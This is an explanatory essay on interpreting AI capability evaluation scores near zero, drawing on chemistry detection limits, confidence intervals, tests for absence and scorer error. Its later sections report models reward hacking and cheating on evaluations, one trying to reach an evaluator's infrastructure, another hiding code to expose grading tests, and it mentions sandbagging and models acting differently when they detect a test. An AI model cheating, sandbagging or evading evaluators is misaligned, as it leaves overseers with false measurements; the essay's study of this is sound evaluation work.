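# Comparing AI capability evaluation scores when a capability is barely present

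## What does it mean for a capability to be weakly present?

A capability evaluation tests what an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do. An evaluator gives the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or answering questions about virology, and reports the share it completes. Developers and governments use the scores for decisions such as whether a model needs stronger safeguards before release. Scores in the middle of the scale are fairly easy to interpret. Near the bottom, a model may succeed so rarely, or under such specific conditions, that one evaluator observes the capability and another does not.

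Suppose two evaluators, A and B, test the same model on the same task. The model has to find a planted flaw in a small server and use it to recover a hidden string of random characters. A lets the model try 20 times, records no successes, and reports a score of 0%. B lets it try 50 times, records three successes, and reports 6%. A regulator who reads both reports wants to know whether the model can do the task.

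### What a success rate belongs to

A run is one attempt by the model at the task, and a scorer marks it as a pass or a failure. Here the scorer is a few lines of code that compare the model's answer with the hidden string; for other tasks it is a second model or a human expert. The harness connects the model to the task and consists of the prompts, the tools, the control loop, the memory, the limits and the code that extracts a final answer. A language model only produces text, so it cannot probe a server unless a harness passes its commands to a computer and returns the output. The budget is the limit the evaluator sets on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), steps, attempts, time or money. Elicitation is the work an evaluator puts into prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do.

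Suppose that A's harness stops the model after 30 commands and discards the oldest output when the model's context fills up, while B's allows 100 commands and keeps a running summary. OpenAI's guidance for outside evaluators, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), describes a similar case, in which a model may finish a multi-step task in a harness that preserves state and retries failed actions but never complete it in a simpler one. Both A's and B's harnesses are defensible, and which is right depends on the claim. For a comparison between models, OpenAI recommends a fixed budget and a shared harness, or a set of standard harnesses chosen in advance. For a claim about what one model can do at its best, it recommends the strongest credible setup. A may have been comparing models, while B may have been testing what one model can do at its best.

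Governments have published similar advice. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a document for third-party evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, treats generating outputs and scoring them separately. It advises evaluators to always score in the same way, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to what they want to learn, because results from a poorly suited prompt show little about what the model could do with a better one.

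A success rate, the probability that a run passes, therefore depends on the model, task, harness and budget. With the scorer fixed, we can write it as p(m, t, h, b). A's result estimates this probability for A's harness and budget, and B's result estimates it for B's. The two estimates share only the model and the task. Saying that "the model's success rate is 6%" leaves out the harness and budget. *Benchmark, Agent, and Tool-Use Harnesses for Large Language Models* (2026), a preprint survey that has not yet been peer reviewed, even claims that the harness layer now determines what a benchmark score means.

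*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) distinguishes having a capability (competence) from showing it (performance). It reports a philosophical account on which a system has a capability if and only if it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Three passes in 50 is not reliable success, but it does show that the system can sometimes do the task, since nobody recovers a long random string by luck. We call a capability in this range "weakly present", and the term covers two conditions. The model may have a low success rate under any harness a competent evaluator would pick, or it may have a respectable rate under a few harnesses and almost no success under the rest. The counts from A and B fit either description, and counts this small also vary by chance.

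### Three limits from analytical chemistry

Chemists who look for traces of lead in water or radioactivity in soil have long had a version of this problem. Their instruments give a fluctuating reading even for a blank, a sample that contains none of the substance, so a small reading from a real sample may be nothing more than that. By the 1960s, "detection limits" meant different things in different laboratories. Lloyd Currie, a chemist at the US National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST), resolved the confusion in *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination* (1968). According to a NIST retrospective with the same title, he applied eight definitions from the literature to one simple measurement, a radioactive source counted for ten minutes against a known background, and got detection limits that differed by a factor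 of nearly 1,000.

Currie separated three levels that the recipes had conflated. *Nomenclature in evaluation of analytical methods, including detection and quantification capabilities* (Currie, 1995), the later international standard, defines them as follows.

A reading above the critical level counts as "detected". The chemist chooses a tolerable probability α of a false detection, 5% by default, and sets the critical level so that a blank sample's reading exceeds it with probability at most α.

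The detection limit is the true amount in the sample at which the reading will exceed the critical level with probability 1 − β. Here β is the tolerable chance of a miss, again 5% by default.

The quantification limit is also a true amount. At that amount, the standard deviation of repeated estimates is no more than a stated fraction of the amount, 10% by default.

If the noise follows a normal distribution with constant standard deviation σ, and the chemist knows the average blank well, the three levels are 1.645σ, 3.29σ and 10σ above the blank. People confuse the first two. A sample whose true content is exactly at the critical level, 1.645σ, gives readings below that level half of the time, so the level used to judge a reading is a poor guide to how much of a substance the method can reliably detect. Currie discusses an older custom in spectroscopy of using 3σ for both purposes, which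 gave false alarms about 0.15% of the time and missed half of the samples whose true content was at the supposed limit.

In an evaluation, the reading is the number of passes. The blank corresponds to the blank rate, which is the pass rate that a model without the capability would get through guessing or scoring errors. The critical level is the smallest number of passes that an evaluator will accept as evidence of the capability. The detection limit is the lowest true success rate that the evaluation would distinguish from the blank rate with a stated probability, and the quantification limit is the lowest true success rate that it can measure with a stated precision.

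A random string is almost impossible to guess, so the blank rate for A and B is practically zero as long as the scorer makes no mistakes, and a single pass counts as a detection. A model with success rate p passes at least once in n runs with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 95% gives a detection limit of 13.9% for A's 20 runs and 5.8% for B's 50. At these limits, the expected number of passes is just under three, which agrees with the 3.00 counts NIST cites from Currie's exact treatment of a measurement with no background.

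The quantification limit is far higher than the detection limit. With 50 runs, the relative standard deviation of the estimate falls to 10% only when the true success rate is 67%. Measuring a success rate of 5% to that precision would take 1,900 runs. The 10% threshold is a convention, and other fields relax it. *Development and preliminary evaluation toward a new tuberculosis treatment monitoring tool*, which applies the current guideline for clinical laboratories, accepts 20%, but even that would take 475 runs. The "6%" in B's report is therefore a poor estimate of the success rate, although the claim that the rate exceeds zero is about as reliable as the scorer.

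A's result is a non-detection. Currie insists that failing to detect a substance does not prove its absence, and recommends always reporting the estimated value and its uncertainty rather than "zero" or "below the detection limit". For A, that means reporting "0 of 20" with an interval.

### A worked example with guessing

Many evaluations have a blank rate well above zero. For example, on a test of 100 multiple-choice questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing and picks at random gets 25 right on average, with a standard deviation of 4.3. An evaluator therefore has to decide how far above 25 a score must be to show that a model knows something.

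Under pure guessing, the number of right answers follows a binomial distribution with 100 trials and probability 0.25. Because counts are whole numbers, no cut-off gives exactly 5%. The chance of 32 or more right answers is 6.9% and the chance of 33 or more is 4.5%, so the critical level is 33 correct. Currie writes the definition as an inequality for this reason, and says to use the actual distribution for discrete data instead of the normal formulas.

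The detection limit is 40.5%, the true accuracy at which the model scores 33 or more with 95% probability. A model whose true accuracy equals the 33% cut-off passes the test only about 54% of the time.

True accuracy still includes lucky guesses. Suppose that the model knows a share s of the answers and guesses at random on the others. Its accuracy is then s + (1 − s)/4, and turning this round gives the usual correction for guessing:

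s = (accuracy − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 40.5% corresponds to s = 20.7%, so a model has to know roughly a fifth of the answers before a 100-question test will reliably distinguish it from a model that knows none. For the same test to estimate s with a relative standard deviation of 10%, the model would have to know roughly 61% of the answers.

| Limit | 100 four-option questions | 20 runs, blank rate zero | 50 runs, blank rate zero |
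|---|---|---|---|
| Critical level (α = 5%) | 33 correct | 1 pass | 1 pass |
| Detection limit (β = 5%) | 40.5% accuracy, or 20.7% of answers known | 13.9% success rate | 5.8% success rate |
| Quantification limit (10% relative standard deviation) | 71% accuracy, or 61% of answers known | 83% success rate | 67% success rate |

These values for the multiple-choice test apply when the questions are a random sample from a larger domain. If the evaluator cares only about these 100 questions, the choice of questions adds no random variation, and knowing 19 answers is enough.

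The correction makes the crude assumption that the model either knows an answer or has no idea. A model that can rule out two of the four options every time, and then guesses, scores 50%. The formula implies that the model knows a third of the answers, when it knows none outright but something about all of them. A model that always picks the first option scores whatever share of the correct answers the test's writer put first. Currie says the most serious pitfall in using detection limits is inadequate attention to the size and variability of the blank. If the evaluator does not know the blank in advance and estimates it from an equally long test of a model without the capability, the critical level rises by a factor of √2, from about 7 right answers above the blank to about 10.

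### Detection limits and capability thresholds

The noise in a test and the number of runs determine its detection limit. A capability threshold is a policy choice, the level at which a developer or regulator requires further safeguards. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) describes one way to set it, by finding the levels that present an unacceptable risk, but acknowledges that evaluators' ability to measure capability levels varies. A test may be unable to detect a capability at a level that gives good reason for concern.

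Currie illustrates the distinction with a hypothetical warning system that looks for chemical precursors of earthquakes, such as radon. Society decides what loss it will accept, and this determines the smallest earthquake the system must detect, which he calls the requisite limit. The system is adequate only if the detection limit of its instruments is at or below the requisite limit. He adds that the designers need a calibration from radon concentration to earthquake magnitude. An AI evaluator similarly needs to link passes on a test to harm in the world, and this link tends to be the weaker part of the argument.

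Suppose the regulator sets the threshold for the server task at a 5% success rate, because an attacker can try many times. A's detection limit is 13.9%. A model exactly at the threshold would produce no passes in 36% of 20-run evaluations, so A's zero is weak evidence that A is below the threshold. With 50 runs the figure falls to 8%, and it takes 59 runs to bring the detection limit down to 5%. The multiple-choice test has the same problem. If the threshold is knowing a tenth of the answers, a model at the threshold reaches the 33 correct answers needed for detection only about half the time, and the test would need roughly 400 questions instead of 100 to detect it reliably. When a threshold lies below the detection limit, a result of "not detected" leaves open whether the model is below the threshold. It is easy to confuse the two limits and read "we found nothing" as "the model is below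 the threshold".

Thresholds far above the blank rate are easier to handle. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, includes an example passage in which a developer commits in advance to treat a score below 60% on a multiple-choice test as strong evidence against expert-level skill in laboratory troubleshooting. Science undergraduates score 60%, and the developer argues that the test is much easier than assisting with real laboratory work. A score of 60% is easy to distinguish from guessing, but the argument holds only if the score reflects what the model could do.

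### Where the chemical analogy fails

Chemists can check a claimed detection limit using samples whose contents they know. For the tuberculosis assay, researchers made 120 observations on blank samples, spread over three days, two lots of reagent and two machines, and another 120 on samples to which they had added a low concentration of the bacterial substance. Chemists can also buy certified reference materials, which are samples whose composition an authority has established. Nobody can supply AI evaluators with a model certified to succeed at a task 5% of the time, because the only way to learn its success rate is to run it through a harness, and the harness itself needs checking. Evaluators can confirm that a positive control, a model known to have the capability, passes. This shows that the harness can detect a strong capability, but doesn't test whether it can detect a weak one.

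The deeper difference is that a better harness changes the quantity being measured, because it raises the success rate, whereas a better instrument gives a better reading of the lead already in a bottle of water. B's harness is therefore not a more sensitive instrument for measuring what A measured. Currie requires a measurement process to be fully specified before anyone quotes a limit for it, and by that standard A and B each have a valid limit, for different processes. He also warns that repeating a measurement reduces random error but not systematic error. With 2,000 more runs, A could get an excellent estimate of how the model performs when its harness cuts it off after 30 commands, but the effect of that cutoff would remain.

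Defining the capability as the best success rate over all harnesses within a given budget might restore the analogy. That rate is fixed, but no evaluator can search every harness, so the best rate an evaluator finds is only a lower bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) treats it as common knowledge that tests only bound capability from below, and builds a formal theory around the further complication that the examinee can choose what the evaluator sees. There is a faint parallel in chemistry, where Currie notes that a laboratory worker in a supposedly blind test may recognise a control sample and handle it with extra care. In an AI evaluation, however, the model corresponds to the sample, and it may itself react to the test. *What Lies Beyond Perception* cites work from 2025 in which researchers fine-tuned models to approximate the capability profile of a weaker model. The detection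 limits calculated above do not hold for a model trained in that way, because they assume that a model succeeds as often under test as it does elsewhere.

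## What do no successes, or only one or two, establish?

A's evaluation ended with no passes in 20 runs. If the model's success rate in A's harness is p and the runs are independent, this result has probability (1 − p)²⁰. That is 36% for a success rate of 5%, 12% for 10% and 1.2% for 20%, so A can rule out high rates but not low ones. By convention, evaluators rule out every rate that would produce no passes less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

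p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The upper bound for A's 20 runs is 13.9%, the same as the detection limit, because both come from the same equation. The detection limit describes a test before it is run, while the upper bound describes which success rates remain possible after a test with no successes. The 95% confidence is a property of the procedure. A model with a success rate above 13.9% would fail all 20 runs less than 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular model has a 95% chance of having a success rate below 13.9%.

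The bound is close to 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Medical researchers call this approximation the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, for series of more than 30 patients. For A's 20 runs, the rule gives 15%, slightly above the exact bound. Evaluators who want a different confidence level can replace 0.05 in the exact formula, as *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* advises for early clinical trials. At 99% confidence, A's bound rises to 20.6%.

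### Intervals for one, two or three passes

The same reasoning gives an interval when there are some passes. The lower end of the exact, or Clopper-Pearson, interval is the pass rate at which a result at least as high as the observed one has a 2.5% probability. The upper end is the pass rate at which a result at least as low has a 2.5% probability. With zero passes, the upper end is 16.8% instead of the one-sided 13.9%, because the two-sided interval allows only 2.5% for error on that side.

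| Result | Estimate | Normal 95% interval | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 in 20 | 0% | 0% to 0% | 0% to 16.8% |
| 1 in 20 | 5% | −4.6% to 14.6% | 0.1% to 24.9% |
| 2 in 20 | 10% | −3.1% to 23.1% | 1.2% to 31.7% |
| 3 in 50 | 6% | −0.6% to 12.6% | 1.3% to 16.5% |

B's three passes in 50 are thus compatible with a success rate anywhere from about 1 in 80 to 1 in 6. Most of A's interval lies inside this range, although checking whether intervals overlap is not a proper test of whether two scores differ.

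The normal interval in the table, which most evaluators learn first, is p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where p̂ is the observed success rate. When p̂ is zero, the square root is also zero, so 20 failures in 20 attempts give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if the true rate were known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows this problem on a real tool-use benchmark of 20 questions, where some intervals have zero width and others extend below 0% or above 100%. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula for large samples.) The bootstrap, which estimates variability by resampling the data, also gives a zero-width interval when p̂ is zero, because resampling 20 failures produces only failures.

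They also simulated evaluations with known success rates, spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% normal interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time on average, but the formula is much less reliable near zero. If the true rate is 5% and there are 20 runs, the interval contains it only 64% of the time, mostly because 36% of such evaluations have no passes.

Bowyer and colleagues consider the exact interval too wide and prefer either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works well in small samples. The choice matters little here, because the Wilson interval for A is 0% to 16.1% and the exact interval is 0% to 16.8%. Both are far better than the interval from the normal formula.

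A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes belief about the success rate before the test. With a uniform prior, A's zero gives an average success rate of 4.5%. With the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice when nothing is known beforehand, it gives 2.4%. After a zero, the estimate depends heavily on the prior. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* therefore argues that evaluators should put what they know into the prior, and warns that an upper bound chosen out of caution can backfire when used in a later calculation. For example, if a regulator ranked models by their 95% upper bounds, a model with no passes in 20 runs (13.9%) would rank as more dangerous than one with five passes in 100 (about 10%), although only the second has shown that it can do the task.

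### How far a zero should move belief

An upper bound doesn't say how much a zero should change a regulator's mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, addresses this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to get harmful outputs from a model. Kaur's harm rate plays the part of the success rate here. The preprint compares two hypotheses, that the rate has an unacceptable value p, or that it has an acceptable value rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the probability of no passes under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second:

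Λ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]ⁿ

Multiplying the odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ gives the new odds. A value of 1 leaves them unchanged, and a small value is strong evidence that the model is acceptable. For A, with an unacceptable rate of 5% and an acceptable rate of 2.5%, Λ is 0.59. A regulator who began with even odds would still put the probability that the model is unacceptable at 37%.

On AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 adversarial prompts, finding no harmful outputs is much weaker evidence when the unacceptable rate is lower. If that rate is 1%, the result divides the odds by about 14. If it is 0.1%, the odds fall only to 77% of what they were, because a model with that rate would usually produce no harmful output in 520 prompts.

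Kaur also calculates that keeping the chance of wrongly certifying a model below 5% takes 299 trials if the true rate of harmful outputs is 1%, and 2,995 if it is 0.1%. Seven of the preprint's eight evaluation suites have at least 299 prompts, and the largest has 2,100. The required sample sizes come from the same upper-bound formula. The 5% is the chance that a model with exactly the stated rate produces no harmful output in the test, not the chance that a certified model is dangerous. After 299 clean trials, the odds of a 1% rate against a 0.5% rate fall by a factor of only 4.5, because a model with a 0.5% rate would pass 22% of the time.

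How far the odds should fall depends on how bad a mistake would be. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and regards releasing an unsafe model as 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs Λ to be 0.01 or less, which requires 915 trials without a success for a 1% threshold and 92,097 for a 0.01% threshold. The server task, which has a 5% threshold, would require 178.

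Two theorems follow from turning the formula round. Suppose no evaluator can afford more than N trials, and the evidence must bring Λ down to some value τ. The lowest unacceptable rate for which a clean result can do this is approximately

p_min = −ln τ / (N(1 − r))

A feasible number of trials is enough above this rate but not below it, however diverse the prompts. With 100,000 trials, r = 0.5 and the undemanding requirement that the odds halve, the boundary is about 1 in 72,000. For rarer harms, the preprint recommends that developers stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The mathematics is elementary, as Kaur acknowledges, and the boundary depends on r. If the acceptable rate is 90% of the unacceptable one (r = 0.9), the boundary is five times as high.

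Single passes are harder to interpret. Kaur finds that, with 520 trials and a 1% rate, a clean result carries 1.4 times as much evidence as one harmful output, measured on a logarithmic scale. But both results count in the model's favour, because a model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful outputs. One pass in 20 on the server task multiplies the odds of a 5% rate against a 2.5% rate by only 1.2, and B's three in 50 multiply them by 2.4, so both results are weak evidence about the rate. When the blank rate is close to zero, however, a single pass is nearly conclusive evidence that the model can do the task at all, while no number of failures is comparably strong evidence that it can't.

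### Weighing a zero with a positive control

A harness that cannot produce a pass will also give a score of zero. Kaur therefore replaces the two rates with q₁ and q₀, the probabilities that the evaluation procedure elicits a success from an unacceptable model and from an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, one failed red-teaming campaign divides the odds that the model is unacceptable by nine. A benchmark with rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 failed prompts to reduce the odds as much. If q₁ and q₀ are 90% and 85%, even five failed campaigns reduce the odds by less than that one campaign. A high attack success rate therefore doesn't prove that a test is good, because the procedure may succeed just as often against acceptable models.

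To estimate q₁, an evaluator runs a positive control through the same harness. If A's control is known to have the capability but also passes none of 20 runs because the harness stops it after 30 commands, A's original result of zero passes is no evidence that the tested model lacks the capability. If the control instead passes three of five runs, A can be 95% confident that its success rate in that harness is at least 19%. A model with a 19% success rate would pass none of 20 runs only 1.5% of the time, so A can say that the tested model is less capable than the control in that harness. A still can't say whether the tested model's success rate is below 5%.

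Kaur reports that laboratories often build suitable control models but almost never publish how often the controls succeed. The quantity q₀ is harder to estimate because it requires a model already known to be acceptable. If the tested model behaves differently when it infers that it is being evaluated, and the control does not, the comparison will make zero successes look like stronger evidence than they are.

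When a drug trial reports no adverse events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* also recommends asking how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. The UK government's AI Security Institute likewise says that an argument that a model is too incapable to be dangerous needs evidence that the evaluators guarded against poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance. It advises less confidence in such an argument as results approach the threshold.

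### Testing for absence

Significance tests usually start by assuming that an effect is absent and check whether the data contradict this. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a paper by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi on the site of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes a test that instead starts by assuming that the success rate is at or above a safety threshold. The test rejects this assumption only if there are few enough passes, so "absent" means that the success rate is below the threshold.

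To limit the chance of wrongly clearing a model with a true success rate of 5% to about 5%, the evaluator can require no successes in 59 runs, at most one in 93, or at most two in 124. The shortest test fails safe models most often. A model with a true success rate of 1% has a 45% chance of failing the 59-run test and a 13% chance of failing the 124-run test. The evaluator has to choose the test in advance. If an evaluator plans 59 runs but extends the test to 93 after seeing one success, the chance of wrongly clearing a model at the threshold rises from 5% to 7.5%.

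A sequential test lets evaluators check results as they arrive without inflating the error in this way. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the sequential probability ratio test, which updates a likelihood ratio after each run and stops when the ratio crosses one of two preset boundaries. They claim that, for models that really lack the capability, this cuts the average number of trials by up to 40% without weakening the guarantees.

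The saving depends on which fixed test the sequential one replaces. The 59-run test can't be any shorter, because a model exactly at the 5% threshold fails 58 times in a row 5.1% of the time, which is more than the permitted error. A test that tolerates passes leaves room for a saving. The 93-run version, for example, clears a model with a true pass rate of 0.6% about 89% of the time. A sequential test with the same targets and the standard boundaries would need only 64 runs to clear a model that never passes, a saving of 31%.

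The paper also covers testing several capabilities at once. Under the Bonferroni correction, an evaluator who wants at most a 5% chance of wrongly clearing any of ten capabilities must allow only a 0.5% chance for each, which raises the minimum number of clean runs per capability from 59 to 104. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited claims that a model lacks a capability rested on too few trials for the thresholds in the accompanying policy claims.

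### When runs share a cause

Kaur's theorems and the tests for absence assume that runs are independent and that the success rate stays fixed. Variation in the rate is harmless if conditions are drawn anew for each run, but it makes their results unreliable when many runs share the same conditions.

Suppose the model solves the server task 10% of the time with half of the reasonable prompt wordings and never with the other half, an average of 5%. If the evaluator picks a new wording at random for each of 59 runs, the chance of no passes is 4.8%, which matches the formula. If the evaluator picks one wording at random and uses it for every run, the chance is just over 50%. The nominal 95% confidence is then really about 50%, and more runs with the same wording will not help. Kaur similarly warns that in adaptive red teaming, an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the last reply,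 has carried out one trial, not a hundred.

Shared causes also affect what zero successes imply for later use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies long tasks that evaluators divide into milestones, starting the model several times from a prepared state at each one. It calculates how many attempts a user could make before the chance of completing the whole task exceeds 1%. For a published record with four milestones and ten failures at each, the number at 97.5% confidence is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if the model keeps its progress.

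Both numbers assume that the success rates measured at the milestones remain upper limits in deployment, regardless of what has happened before. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues show how a hidden common factor can make this assumption false. Suppose a model passes two milestones when some shared condition holds, which happens in 5% of fresh attempts, and otherwise passes neither. Multiplying the two 5% success rates gives a 0.25% chance of passing both in a row, but the true chance is 5%. Testing each milestone separately would not reveal this dependence.

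### More runs or more tasks

An evaluator with 100 runs could use them all on one task or try 100 tasks once each. If the regulator cares only about the server task, using all 100 runs on it is the right choice. If that task represents a class of servers, repeated runs add less information than runs on different tasks, because the model tends to succeed or fail on the same tasks each time.

Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, which is the variance of the score divided by what it would be if all runs were independent. Here m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the intra-class correlation, the extent to which runs at the same task resemble each other more than runs at different tasks do. If they are no more alike, ρ is 0, and if every run at a task has the same outcome, ρ is 1. With ten tasks, ten runs at each and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9,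 so the 100 runs give as much information as about 53 independent ones. Even unlimited runs at ten tasks would give no more information than 10/ρ independent runs, or 100 in this case.

Evaluators need to take more care when interpreting a score of zero. Kaur notes that putting 53 into the binomial formula is only a rough approximation, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each task has its own success rate drawn from a common distribution. If the average rate is 5%, the chance of no passes in 100 runs is 0.6% if the runs are independent, 2.8% under the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.1, and 39% with ρ = 0.74.

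The larger value comes from measured data. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) applied the design effect to problems that share a source instead of repeated runs at one problem. In GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems that reuses each template with different details, ρ was 0.74. Scores from 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, ρ was only 0.037, but 40 tasks from two repositories still gave a score only about as precise as 26 tasks drawn at random.

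In the ten-template design, nominal 95% intervals that ignored the clustering contained the true score about half the time. Evaluators can't correct for clustering using only the data from a badly concentrated test, since results from one repository contain no information about how repositories differ. Qiu instead estimates ρ from earlier results on other problems or models, which restored roughly the right coverage for average success rates. The study covers a small mathematics model and programming systems that solved between 10% and 90% of their tasks, so its values of ρ may not carry over to a capability that is barely present.

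### From tested tasks to untested ones

Using the design effect means treating the tested tasks as a random sample of the tasks that matter, but often they are not. According to Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, whether an evaluator can draw conclusions about a whole family of tasks from part of it depends on whether the claim is about average performance or every case.

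An evaluator may want to estimate a model's average score to within ε in each of the m environments where it will work, each with its own distribution of tasks. If the environments have nothing in common, the number of tests must grow in proportion to m/ε², so the evaluator can do no better than test each one separately. If they overlap, the evaluator can draw tasks from one shared distribution and weight each result by the task's frequency in the environment of interest divided by its frequency in the shared distribution. The number of tests then grows as (1 + V) log(m)/ε², where V, the χ²-radius, measures how far the environments lie from the best shared distribution. If each environment consists of a different half of one pool of tasks, V is at most 1, and adding environments requires very few extra tests.

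This offers no efficient way to detect rare successes. Distinguishing a 1% success rate from zero requires an ε smaller than 1%, which makes 1/ε² more than 10,000.

Wu and colleagues prove that testing can fail completely when a claim covers every case. They model the system as a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logic gates that answers 0 or 1 for each string of n bits. One circuit always answers 0, and another answers 1 only on a short block of consecutive inputs at an unknown position. An evaluator who never queries the block cannot tell the two circuits apart, and a circuit needs only a few extra gates to contain such a block. With 40-bit inputs and a block of 2,001 inputs, an evaluator who makes 137 million queries has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block.

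In a capability evaluation, the block could be a few unusual prompts on which the model succeeds. They would barely raise the average success rate, by about two in a billion in this example, but an attacker who found one could reuse it. The theorem covers the worst case for a very broad class of circuits, and the paper predicts, without proof, that something similar holds for neural networks. Knowing the system's structure can remove the difficulty. For example, if the evaluator knows that the system computes a parity function (whether a fixed subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones), any wrong parity function gives the wrong answer on exactly half of all inputs, and 20 random queries would miss the error about once in a million tests. Nobody has shown that language models have a comparable structure.

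## How do false passes and false failures distort a low score?

The bounds and intervals in the last section hold only if every recorded pass and failure is real. In the server task, a model cannot guess the hidden string, but it may find a copy that the evaluator left in a configuration file, or a solution published on the internet. Its run is a false pass because it counts as a success although the model has not shown the capability. A false failure occurs when a model that could do the task refuses to try, or when a fault keeps the server from starting.

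Let p be the share of runs in which the model would complete the task as intended. The sensitivity is the probability that such a run counts as a pass, and the false-pass rate is the probability that any other run does. On average, the evaluator observes

observed rate = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-pass rate

For a model without the capability, p is zero and the formula gives the blank rate. If p is 1%, the sensitivity is 90% and the false-pass rate is 2%, real successes add 0.9 percentage points to the observed rate and false passes add 1.98. The observed rate is therefore 2.9%, and about 69% of the passes are false. The scorer judges about 98% of attempts correctly, but nearly all of those are failed attempts. If the true success rate were 50%, the observed rate with the same scorer would be 46%, and only about 2% of the passes would be false.

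Small differences between scorers therefore produce large differences between low scores. With p at 1% and the sensitivity at 90%, the results are:

| False-pass rate | Observed rate | Share of passes that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 2% | 2.9% | 69% |
| 3% | 3.9% | 77% |

False passes also raise the critical level. B's three passes in 50 runs counted as a detection because the blank rate was nearly zero. If the false-pass rate were 2%, a model without the capability would get three or more passes 7.8% of the time, so B would need four passes to count as a detection.

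### Correcting the observed rate

Solving the formula for p gives an estimate of the true success rate:

p = (observed rate − false-pass rate) / (sensitivity − false-pass rate)

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, it turns an observed 2.88% back into 1%.

The correction removes the bias but increases the random error. With 100 runs, the standard error of the corrected estimate is 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.0 for a perfect scorer. Reducing it to half a point would take about 1,450 runs, whereas a perfect scorer would need 400. The corrected estimate can also be negative, which means the evaluator saw fewer passes than false passes alone would produce on average. In 100 runs, the example model has a 21% chance of recording at most one pass, and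 one pass gives an estimate of −1.1%. Evaluators should keep negative estimates in their calculations, because rounding them up to zero would make an average over many tasks too high.

All of this assumes that the evaluator knows the scorer's error rates. The evaluator can measure the false-pass rate by running a model without the capability and counting the passes in these blank runs. If 50 blank runs produce no passes, the 95% upper bound on the false-pass rate is 5.8%. That is twice the observed rate in the example and more than six times the contribution of real successes. It would take 332 blank runs without a pass to bring the bound below 0.9%. Mistakes about the sensitivity distort the estimate less. If the sensitivity is 80% instead of the assumed 90%, the corrected estimate should be 1.13% instead of 1%.

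A weak model may also be the wrong blank, because it can't find the loopholes that a stronger model finds. CAISI's *Background* (2025), part of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation's write-up on cheating, describes an alternative. Researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic built "impossible" versions of common benchmarks, on which every pass must be false. An evaluator can run the tested model itself on such a version. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

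The resulting rate may be too high to use in the correction, because a model that can't solve a task honestly has more reason to cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a cyber task that a configuration error had made unsolvable. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure.

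### Passes obtained by cheating

Evaluators who find cheating have to decide how to score it. The evaluation organisation METR faces this decision with its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model is expected to succeed half the time. METR runs the model six times on each of more than a hundred software tasks, fits a curve of success against task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

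The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. According to its developer, OpenAI, human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a shortcut in the task or scorer. Removing those successes lowered the estimate to about 6 hours.

The time horizon of OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 Sol depended largely on how cheating was scored. METR (2026) found more cheating in it than in any public model it had tested on the same type of harness. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests used to grade its work, and in another it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. Counting cheating as failure, which is METR's standard practice, gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% interval 5 to 40). Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400), and counting them as successes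 gave more than 270 hours.

METR does not regard any of these numbers as a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, but based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. (OpenAI had to approve the report before publication. METR says that the review did not change its conclusions.)

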